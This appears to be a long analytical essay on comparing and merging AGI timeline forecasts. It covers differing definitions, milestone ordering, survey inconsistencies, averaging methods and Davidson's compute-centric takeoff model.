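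Amodei's forecast about code included a number and a deadline, but people still disagreed about whether it came true. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The Ledger scored this as a miss. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* called it "probably false in a straightforward sense", although Amodei seemed to have claimed that it was "absolutely true". A year after the forecast, a blogger who had expected to laugh at it concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei was wrong only in putting it too simply.

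These judges could disagree because Amodei had not specified whose code he meant or how to count it. He could have meant all the code in the world or only Anthropic's, and he could have been including throwaway scripts or only code that ends up in a product. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026. By that measure, AI had probably not reached 90% eight months after the deadline, though it was close. This fits Todd's rule, which would allow until September 2026.

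The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much more it lets programmers get done, which is what most people want to know. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff added, yet they reported working only 20 to 40% faster. A leader can therefore be nearly right about an easily counted milestone while listeners draw the wrong conclusion about productivity.

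Todd's rule comes from claims about the near future, and nobody knows if it works for longer-range ones. If it did, and the wait were up to three times as long as forecast, the powerful AI that Anthropic predicted in March 2025 would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031, and Musk's superhuman digital AI between the end of 2027 and August 2030. Leaders know what their next product will be, which helps with a six-month forecast but much less with one for several years ahead. No such rule can be applied to "quite scary" or "the eve of the singularity", because neither describes an event whose delay could be measured.

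### Dates that look alike

A newspaper could print several of these dates in one list of AGI forecasts, and five of the eight would include 2027.

| Date | Who, and when | What arrives | What kind of date it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Nobel-level AI for remote work, in millions of copies | An expectation in one document and a possibility in another |
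| 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Likely, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| 2027 | *State of AI Report 2026* | "AGI", undefined | No probability given |
| End of 2027 | Musk, August 2026 | AI that is superhuman at anything digital | A flat prediction |
| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Amodei, June 2026 | The same milestone as Anthropic's in 2025 | Likely, if scaling laws hold |
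| March 2028 | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Automated AI research | A goal |
| November 2030 | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | A system that passes four tests, including building a model car | A median |
| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | A median, if the panel agrees before 2100 that it has arrived |

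OpenAI and Lifland and colleagues give dates for nearly the same event, and the dates seem to differ by only a few months. But OpenAI set its goal a year earlier, before anyone had measured the recent acceleration, and did not say how likely it was to succeed. Musk and Anthropic both give dates for AI that does remote work better than people, but Anthropic's definition requires millions of copies and covers "most relevant fields", while Musk's has no such requirement and covers "anything".

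## Which milestones must come first, and forecasts that break the order

If reaching one milestone guarantees that another has been reached, a consistent forecaster can't give the second a later median date than the first. Whether the guarantee holds depends on how their definitions treat details such as cost and physical work.

### Which milestones guarantee others

In each row, AI that reaches the milestone on the left has also reached the one in the middle, if the assumption on the right is true.

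| Milestone | Guarantees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people (AI Impacts' HLMI) | Every cognitive task, better and more cheaply (HLMI in the survey for 2025) | None |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them (HLMI in the 2019 survey) | The "human workers" that machines beat are at least as good as the median one |
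| AI Impacts' HLMI | Every occupation (FAOL) | An occupation is a task or consists of tasks |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | TED-AI | "Human workers" includes the top experts |
| FAOL | Most professions, as well as a typical human (Müller and Bostrom's HLMI) | Workers are at least as good at their own job as a typical human |
| TED-AI | SAR | AI research is not an exception to "virtually all" tasks, and the AI can do it with 1% of a company's computing power |
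| SAR | AC | None |
| TED-AI | AGI as the LEAP panel dated it | The exceptions don't include much of any non-physical occupation, the AI costs at most five times as much as people, and a company sells it |
| World GDP 15% above its previous peak | World growth of 10% in a year | None |

The last row matters because, as METR notes, some definitions of AGI depend on economic effects, such as growth of 10% a year, rather than on capabilities. A forecaster who expects a year of 15% growth must expect growth to reach 10% no later than that year, but the forecast implies nothing about what any AI system can do.

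The definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel has an explicit price limit, and the definition of TED-AI does not. But the test for TED-AI limits the price indirectly, because the AI must be able to do any tenth of American remote jobs with half of the country's AI computing power. If that much computing costs less than five times those workers' pay, TED-AI meets the panel's cost condition.

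In RAND's report, Sarma and colleagues write that TED-AI sets a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's HLMI because it compares AI with experts instead of typical practitioners. They assume that reaching TED-AI implies reaching HLMI, but TED-AI covers only cognitive tasks. It guarantees that AI can do "most human professions", as HLMI requires, only if most professions need no physical work or the AI can control good enough robots. AI Impacts' HLMI sets a higher bar than TED-AI, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

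Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is easier than doing every task. The researchers gave 2047 for every task, so they could not consistently give a later date for AGI under this definition. Their date for it might be much earlier.

For many pairs, the definitions allow either milestone to come first:

- Fast economic growth and Metaculus's four tests: the economy could boom without anyone building a model car with AI, and a system could pass every test and be too expensive to use widely.
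- SAR and the panel's AGI: a company could prefer AI researchers to human ones while AI still fails at law or accounting. Equally, AI could beat nine in ten professionals in every office job without matching the best AI researchers.
- Amodei's "powerful AI" and TED-AI: powerful AI has to beat Nobel Prize winners only in most relevant fields, but millions of copies must be able to run at once.
- AI Impacts' HLMI and Metaculus's "general" system: machines that together can do every task could still be separate machines, whereas Metaculus requires one unified system, and somebody has to announce it.

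### What a reversal shows

When forecasts put a milestone before another that it guarantees, the explanation depends on whether the same people gave both dates. The AI Impacts surveys randomly assigned researchers to questions, so the reversal between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations must come from the questions. No researcher gave both dates, so the reversal doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent.

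If the two groups were not chosen at random, they may simply disagree. Metaculus users and published researchers differ in many ways, and any of these differences could explain a reversal between their forecasts.

A person whose answers reverse the order contradicts themselves. In the simplest case, they say a single milestone is less likely to have arrived by a later date than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 such answers from 206 people in 2023, about 3% of the answers to the questions about dates. All of these people had published at leading AI venues.

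Even these contradictions may come from misreading the question rather than from incoherent beliefs. Suppose someone gives 50% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 20% for 50 years. These are impossible as cumulative probabilities, which can't fall over time. But they add up to 100%, so the person may have been dividing 100% among three periods. Grace and colleagues suspected this kind of misunderstanding, and discarded a further 117 answers that added up to 100% from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

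Psychologists have found both kinds of reversal outside AI. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events that might happen the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't happen without the first, but its average estimate was more than three times as high, 0.47% against 0.14%. An invasion gives people a reason to imagine the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They also found it within individuals. After reading a description of a politically active woman called Linda, 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

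Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, is a more general account. Under this theory, people judge the probability of descriptions of events, and a more detailed description usually seems more probable. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%.

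Support theory could explain part of the reversal in the AI Impacts surveys. "Full automation of labor" isn't reached if even one occupation remains unautomated. Under the theory, earlier questions about surgeons, AI researchers and other occupations that might not be automated make it seem more probable that at least one won't be, which leads respondents to give a later date. The theory doesn't show how much of the 69 years this effect accounts for.

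### A Millennium Prize problem and "every task"

The researchers surveyed in 2023 also broke the order on a smaller scale. They gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047. Of the 39 narrower tasks in the same survey, solving a famous open problem in mathematics had the latest date, 2050. In the full wording, reported in Grace and colleagues, the AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and must solve one "without more input from humans". Solving such a problem is a task, so the date for every task should be no earlier than the date for this one.

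One possible defence is that HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, so they could reach it without solving any of the problems if no person could ever solve one. But the list isn't limited to the seven Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians sometimes solve problems that have been open for decades. Machines that were better than people at all of mathematics would presumably solve one too, although it might take them a while.

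A better defence is that three years is a small enough gap for chance to have produced the reversal. The date for the mathematics problem comes from about 250 people and the date for AI doing every task from 1,714. Such dates can vary widely between groups. When Grace and colleagues compared the old and new venues, the two groups' dates for proving publishable theorems differed by about a month, but their dates for beating professional testers at all Atari games differed by four and a half years.

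This reversal can be tested on individuals, unlike the one between tasks and occupations. Each person dated four of the 39 tasks, so if tasks were assigned at random, about one in ten of the HLMI group, or some 175 people, dated both milestones. Their answers should be in the published data. If many of them dated HLMI before the single task, they contradicted themselves. If few did, the reversal came from differences between the people who answered each question.

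Another result suggests that respondents didn't take "every" literally. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they began working in it. Extending each person's rate of progress gave a median of 19 years to reach human level. Half of the projections were longer than that, and AI can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level. Yet the forecast date for every task was only 24 years away, which looks more like a date for a typical area of AI than for the last one.

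AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 24 years before the date researchers had forecast for the hardest of the 39 tasks. Live Science reported that OpenAI's solution took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI does a paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. OpenAI's agents may have used a stronger model than any on sale, but even if that model scored much higher, AI would still be far from able to do every task.

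The only disputable condition in the survey's wording is "without more input from humans". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The panel question that Murphy and colleagues report is easier to meet on this point because it also counts AI that "substantially" assists in solving a Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes solution meets it whichever account is right.

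The researchers seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. Few people could solve a Millennium Prize problem, while many can complete a freelance project to a professional standard. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem while it was still failing at most of the freelance projects in the index. A forecaster has no logical reason to put the task that people find easier first, unless one task includes the other.

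### A test for real disagreement

The rule of order can also show that two forecasters disagree about AI and aren't just using different definitions. Suppose Ana dates a harder milestone to 2030, and Ben dates an easier one to 2040. If reaching the harder milestone guarantees that the easier one has been reached, Ana must date the easier one to 2030 or earlier, and Ben must date the harder one to 2040 or later. They are therefore at least ten years apart under either definition.

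This test can reveal a disagreement but can't rule one out. If Ana had dated the easier milestone to 2030 and Ben the harder one to 2040, they might agree completely, or they might disagree by more than ten years. For example, the median volunteer in the survey for 2025 dated every cognitive task to 2030, and the AI Impacts researchers dated every task to 2047. The definitions could account for that gap, although the difference between the groups and the time between the forecasts probably matter too.

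TED-AI and the panel's AGI are a good case for the test because TED-AI is roughly the harder milestone. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported medians for TED-AI that work out to about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and its median expert gave 2050 for AGI, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the harder milestone are therefore about 21 and 17 years earlier than the panel's median for the easier one.

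The definitions could still explain some of this gap, because the panel's AGI must succeed in every non-physical occupation, be on sale and be recognised by most of the panel. The table includes a generous delay for each requirement. These delays are guesses, meant to show how long they would have to be to close the gap.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| TED-AI, median in April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
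| Five years to master the last non-physical occupation | Mid-2034 | Mid-2038 |
| One year until a company sells the system | Mid-2035 | Mid-2039 |
| Three years until most of the panel agrees | Mid-2038 | Mid-2042 |
| Panel's median, if it agrees before 2100 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Remaining gap | About 12 years | About 8 years |

Without the condition that the panel agrees before 2100, its median is about 2057, and the remaining gaps grow to about 19 and 15 years. Allowing five years for the last occupation is also generous, given that these forecasters expect AI by then to do research as well as the best human scientists. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which would leave hardly any exceptions.

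A deliberate slowdown is harder to allow for. In April the AI Futures Project had not yet settled whether its forecasts allowed for one. The panel's definition makes no assumption about a slowdown, so its members could allow for regulation or war. With the nine years of delay in the table, the panel would agree by 2050 only if TED-AI arrived by 2041. Suppose Lifland gave that a 65% chance without a slowdown. The panel's median answers imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. To get 40%, a forecaster who otherwise shared Lifland's views would have to see about a 38% chance of a slowdown that delays TED-AI beyond 2041. Some panellists may think that, but a shared definition of AGI would not bring their dates in line with Lifland's, because they would still disagree about politics.

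Comparing the panel's date with the newest TED-AI forecast would exaggerate the disagreement. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and the middle of that range implies a date more than 20 years before the panel's. But they had just read METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out six months after the panel answered. Some panellists would presumably give earlier dates now.

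The two sides also disagree about when AI will reach a milestone that needs no definition of AGI, an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success on METR's software tasks. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened, so eight hours was about 2.4 doublings away. In April, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months, and Lifland estimated four and a half. If either rate held, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, but the median expert on the panel said 2030. Both sides started from nearly the same horizon, and a three-year difference over 2.4 doublings could easily grow into a decade or more by the time of AGI.

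### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguous definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. They point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, share a model and a set of definitions, but in April their medians for TED-AI were four years apart.

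The panel's question about the Millennium Prize problems is stronger evidence, because many more people answered it. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. They all answered the same question. A few may have read "substantially" more strictly than others, but that can hardly explain the gap between 81% and 30%.

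RAND's judgement is right, but it is consistent with definitions explaining either 5% or 95% of the disagreement. The share depends on which forecasts one compares. Differences in the questions explained essentially the whole gap between AI Impacts' random groups. For TED-AI and the panel's AGI, definitions explain at most nine years of the gap under the allowances above, which is about half of it if one uses the panel's conditional date of 2050 and about a third with 2057.

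## Merging answers to different questions into one date

Working out how much of a gap between forecasts comes from their definitions is laborious, and there is often too little evidence to finish. A quicker approach is to pool the answers to both questions and publish one date. In December 2024, Adamczewski did this with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose respondents gave 2047 for machines that can do every task (HLMI) and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation (FAOL). The merged forecast was a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

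### From three answers to one curve

The gamma curve that AI Impacts fitted to each respondent's three answers has only two adjustable parameters, so it can usually match two of the answers but not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski used flexible curves that match all three answers, which corrected some badly distorted individual forecasts but hardly changed the combined result.

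Adamczewski then pooled the curves for both questions. AI Impacts had asked more than twice as many people about HLMI as about FAOL, so he resampled the FAOL answers, counting some of them more than once, until each question carried half the weight. For each year he took the median of the pooled probabilities, whereas AI Impacts had taken the mean. The resulting date, 2073, is the year by which half of the pooled curves reach a probability of 50%.

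Anyone who combines years instead of probabilities has little choice but to use the median, because a few answers of "never", recorded as 100 million years, raise the mean far above the typical answer. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which FAOL would have a 50% chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years away.

### How the mean and the median part ways

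With probabilities, both averages work, but they can give different dates. Suppose three people give these chances that a milestone will have arrived:

| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2080 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25% | 45% | 60% | 65% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

The median reaches 50% in 2060 and the mean in about 2067. In 2040 the mean is higher than the median because A's confidence pulls it up, but later C's low forecast holds it down. Even if A and B became certain, the mean couldn't pass 67%, so it never reaches 80%, while the median does in 2080. The median here is B's forecast, so it would stay the same if C had given 40% by 2100.

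Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it for HLMI, for FAOL and for all four occupations that the survey named. FAOL is the extreme case. Respondents who estimated the chance of FAOL within 20 years gave a mean of 12% and a median of 2%, because most saw almost no chance and a minority saw a substantial one. By 2080 and 2100, the fitted FAOL curves fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, which is a sharper split than the HLMI answers ever show.

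When a group is split almost evenly between two extreme answers, one person can move the median from one extreme to the other. If 51 of 101 people say 0% and 50 say 100%, the median is 0%, but it becomes 100% if one person switches from 0% to 100%. The same switch moves the mean by only about one percentage point, though nobody in the group gave an answer near the mean of about 50%.

### What pooling did and what the median did

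Adamczewski changed the pool and the kind of average, so the step from 2047 to 2073 combines two effects. The published curves can be used to roughly separate them. If both questions have equal weight, the mean for the pool lies halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves. The third row below gives an estimate of this mean, assuming that probabilities rise evenly between the published points.

| Questions | Average | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
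|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both | Mean (estimate) | About 2036 | 2080 or a little earlier | After 2116 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling explains nearly all of the change in the 50% date. It moves the date from 2047 to the 2070s or around 2080, and using the median then moves it earlier by a few years at most.

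Pooling with the median instead of the mean changes the other two dates much more. The 20% date becomes about 12 years later, and the 80% date becomes 2103, which is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. The mean could not give an 80% date that early. The FAOL curve is at 50% in 2116, so the average of the two curves would be only 75% that year even if HLMI were certain by then.

As a result, the merged forecast looks more certain than the forecasts it combines. Its 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 for HLMI alone, even though it includes a second group whose answers were later and more divided. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether you combine probabilities or years.

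### One headline or two

Adamczewski's main reason for pooling is that people will repeat a single date whatever the survey's designers do. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers have mostly heard the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Publishing two separate results also lets writers pick the convenient one.

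He also points out that AI Impacts had already arrived at 2047 by pooling answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities. By this argument, anyone who objects to merging tasks with occupations should also object to the 2047 date.

The comparison is good, but the two cases differ. Someone who names the year when HLMI will be 50% likely and someone who gives the chance of HLMI within 20 years are plainly dating the same event. The survey does not show whether people who read "every task" and people who read "every occupation" had the same event in mind.

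The 2073 date is also hard to tie to a specific event. Adamczewski suggests the wording "automate all tasks or occupations". Taken literally, that happens as soon as machines can do either, so its date could be no later than 2047. His shortest version uses the phrase "full automation", as does an automatically generated summary under the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The phrase is close to the survey's label for FAOL, which the respondents dated to 2116.

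Even if the two wordings describe the same event, averaging their dates helps only if the wordings bias answers in opposite directions and by similar amounts. If FAOL respondents mistakenly allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, 2047 is the better date, and pooling makes the forecast 26 years too late. If HLMI respondents forgot about the hardest tasks, 2116 is better, and pooling makes the forecast 43 years too early.

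Adamczewski also chose to weight the questions equally. Counting every answer once would have given HLMI 69% of the weight and moved the estimated 50% date, using the mean, from 2080 to about 2068. But that weighting would only reflect how AI Impacts divided its sample.

A headline also has room for "2047 or 2116, depending on the wording," which shows readers that the answers are unstable. Adamczewski advises against quoting a single median year. He prefers to give the 20% and 80% dates along with the spread of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. Some of that spread comes from differences between the questions, not between the respondents. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

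### Epoch AI's two averages

Adamczewski merged two questions from one survey. Epoch AI, in a literature review of forecasts made up to about the start of 2023, merged ten forecasts by different people using different methods. It labelled them all "TAI/AGI", for transformative AI or AGI, and warned that they "forecast slightly different things". For some of them "slightly" is an understatement:

| Forecast | What arrives | 50% date | Weight |
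|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | |
| Biological anchors (Ajeya Cotra) | Transformative AI, once developers can afford the computing power that nature's example suggests it needs | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Phase transitions | The next shift to a much faster-growing kind of economy | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Whole brain emulation | A detailed working simulation of a human brain | 2064 | 0.03 |
| *Judgements* | | | |
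| Samotsvety | AI that passes a tough Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | A system that passes four tests, including assembling a model car | 2039 | 0.23 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2059 | 0.08 |

Epoch AI averaged the five models and the five judgement-based forecasts separately, which gave 50% dates of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. Eight staff members set the weights according to how much they trusted each forecast.

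It also used two methods. For the models it took a weighted mean of probabilities, treating each weight as the chance that the model's assumptions are right. For the judgements it used the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give 10% and 1%, so the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second forecaster gives 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. He couldn't use the geometric mean on the survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can determine the result for the whole group.

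Epoch AI says that its totals are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave them 0.14. Applied to the same five models, the first person's weights give about a 41% chance of TAI by 2050, and the second person's give about 16%.

In the comments on *Literature review of TAI timelines*, the forum version of the review, a reader asked whether a linear average makes sense for the forecasts that assume a particular path to transformative AI, most obviously brain emulation. It does if the models are rival theories of when one event will happen, but not if they are separate routes to the event, because then the event happens as soon as any route succeeds. If one route has a 30% chance of succeeding by 2050 and an independent one has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%, while the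 average is 25%.

The comments also mention 2067, the midpoint of the two medians. That date would combine forecasts about a conversation test, a model car, a simulated brain and an economic transition. It would include Cotra twice, with different thresholds. Her later forecast of 2040 counts among the judgements, and by then she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. The Samotsvety forecast, which has the largest weight among the judgements, doesn't fit well with forecasts of economic change. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* includes the remark that economic impact will probably lag behind cutting-edge capabilities.

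### Dashboards and shared charts

Current averages mix events in much the same way. According to *Timeline* (2026), a running list of AI predictions, a dashboard by Goodheart Labs combined questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into a single AGI date. On 23 May 2026, that date was 2031, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2043. The questions include Turing-test markets and AGI questions in the style of Metaculus. An AI could pass a Turing test years before any AI assembles a model car, so 2031 may be too late for the first event and too early for the second.

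An average like this can also move later when AI advances. Metaculus's latest medians are September 2027 for the weakly general system in Anthony's question and November 2030 for the general one, with a midpoint of about April 2029. If a company then announced a system that passed the weaker tests, that question would close, and an average of the questions still open would jump 19 months to November 2030.

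FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the forecasts of 15 people and groups, without averaging them, under a single definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Dario Amodei's date, for example, is for "powerful AI", which has to run in millions of copies. The gap between his date and anyone else's is therefore unreliable, but changes in each forecaster's date over time are more reliable, provided the forecaster kept to one definition. Everyone on the chart who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

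A loose verbal summary may be the safest way to merge forecasts. 80,000 Hours lists the years by which five groups saw a 25% chance of AGI: 2026, 2027, 2029, 2032 and 2047. The mean is 2032 and the median is 2029, but neither is a date for any particular event, because the groups defined AGI differently. 80,000 Hours instead gave some weight to every group and concluded that experts think AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. That conclusion is vague enough to hold despite the different definitions.

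### When answers can share a date

Merging answers is defensible when the question writers meant the same event and the wordings differ only in how they present it. One way to check is to ask whether the same evidence would settle both questions. Asking respondents to name a year for HLMI and asking for its probability by a given year pass this check, so a single HLMI date is reasonable even though the two formats produce different dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' milestones of 90% and 99% of human tasks fail it, and a merged date would correspond to some unstated share of tasks in between.

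High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are a borderline case for merging. Adamczewski merged them because their definitions nearly coincide, but many respondents seem to have dated two different events. His merged dates are a fair summary of one survey if they appear next to the separate dates, but a poor substitute for them.

Forecasts from different teams can also pass the check if they use one definition and date from about the same time, but it can be hard to find out what each team was forecasting. For example, 80,000 Hours lists Samotsvety's forecast of a 28% chance by 2030 under Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI, while Epoch AI reports the same forecast but describes the milestone as a Turing test.

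## Estimating the time between two milestones

A reader who has a date for one milestone can estimate the date of a later one by adding the expected time between them. Lifland got his April 2025 date for AGI by adding a year to his date for automated coding. Unlike pooling, this method treats the milestones as separate events, but it depends on a good estimate of the interval and careful arithmetic.

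### Why medians do not simply add

Suppose a forecaster thinks milestone A is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and milestone B is equally likely to follow 0, 1 or 10 years later. The median date for A is 2030 and the median interval is one year, which add up to 2031. If the length of the interval has nothing to do with when A arrives, B has nine equally likely dates:

| A arrives in | B follows at once | B follows after 1 year | B follows after 10 years |
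|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | 2038 |
| 2030 | 2030 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 2040 | 2040 | 2041 | 2050 |

Four of these dates are 2031 or earlier and four are 2040 or later, so the median for B is 2038, seven years after the date given by adding the medians. B is late if either step has a long delay. Each step has a two-in-three chance of avoiding one, but the chance that both do is only four in nine.

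However, the date of A and the interval between A and B are often related. For example, rapid progress in AI research could bring A forward and also shorten the wait for B. If an early A always goes with a short interval, B arrives in 2028, 2031 or 2050. The median is then 2031, which equals the median date of A plus the median interval, and the other percentiles add up in the same way. But the forecast is more spread out than if the date and interval were independent, because 2050 has a one-in-three chance instead of one in nine. If an early A always goes with a long interval, B arrives in 2031, 2038 or 2040, and the median is 2038, the same as in the independent case.

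Subtracting medians has the same problem. In the table, the medians for A and B are eight years apart, although the median interval is one year. Means can be added whatever the relationship, so the mean date for B is about 2036 in all three cases. But the mean date is undefined if a forecaster gives any chance that the milestone will never happen.

### Davidson's model: from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

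The best-known attempt to calculate the time between two milestones is Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from being very useful to being far more powerful. Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated the time from AI that "could readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

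"Readily" means organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means there is enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for everyone who now does the task. Both milestones are therefore about feasibility. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could take AI to 5%, and at 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

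The model measures the distance between the milestones in "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that the 100% milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% milestone, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence for this was weak. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be needed, for a factor of about 100,000. A comparison of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only about 100.

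He then estimated how long companies would take to close that gap. A simple calculation, which assumed that AI gave no help with research, gave eight years. Companies could gain a factor of ten by devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to their biggest training run, and the remaining factor of 1,000 would come from better chips, better algorithms and more spending. A more detailed simulation under the same assumption gave about 12 years.

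Help from AI cut this to about five years. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, and total output doubles if AI keeps pace on its own half. AI can do more than keep pace because a company can run many copies, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess about how severe this bottleneck is, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. That is between 2 and 8 times for half the tasks, and between 4 and 64 times for three quarters. Faster research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks and speeds up research further.

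Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The table shows the results for two assumptions about the computing power needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. AGI here means AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks. The intervals include only the runs that reached full automation before 2100.

| Median computing power needed for AGI | Median date for 100% of tasks | Median interval from 20% to 100% | 10th to 90th percentile of the interval |
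|---|---|---|---|
| About 10³⁶ operations (main estimate) | 2043 | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |
| About 10³¹ operations | Late 2033 | 1.7 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

His own estimate, which allowed for factors the model left out, had about the same median, three years, but a wider range, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th. He gave more weight to a sudden jump in ability, which would shorten the interval, and to ordinary delays in collecting data and putting AI to use, which would lengthen it.

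The two rows show why the interval should be quoted with its forecast date. If AGI is easier to build, it comes about ten years sooner and the interval is also shorter. One reason the interval shrinks is that the distance between the milestones can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI. Another is that the largest training run would still use a small share of the world's chips when the interval began, so companies could quickly increase that share.

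For a fixed difficulty of AGI, a wider distance between the 20% and 100% milestones makes the interval longer but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI exists earlier and has more time to help with research. A forecaster who is mainly unsure how hard AGI is should expect an early start to go with a short interval, and adding medians works fairly well. If the main uncertainty is how far apart the milestones are, an early start goes with a long interval, as in the example where adding the medians gave a date seven years too early.

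Davidson also thought AGI would probably lead to superintelligence, AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, in less than a year. Algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and AGI would multiply the work going into them by more than ten. He accepted that training runs lasting several months might slow this down. Ord (2026) puts that objection in mathematical terms in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Progress can approach infinity at a definite date only if the "generation time", the time each round of AI building better AI takes, rapidly shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that, but if every round takes at least three months, at most four can happen in a year.

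### How the estimate looks in 2026

Davidson's 2023 numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In his forecasts, he cautiously assumed that human effort alone would double the efficiency of the relevant algorithms every two and a half years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) assumes that software is currently improving fivefold a year, which is a doubling about every five months.

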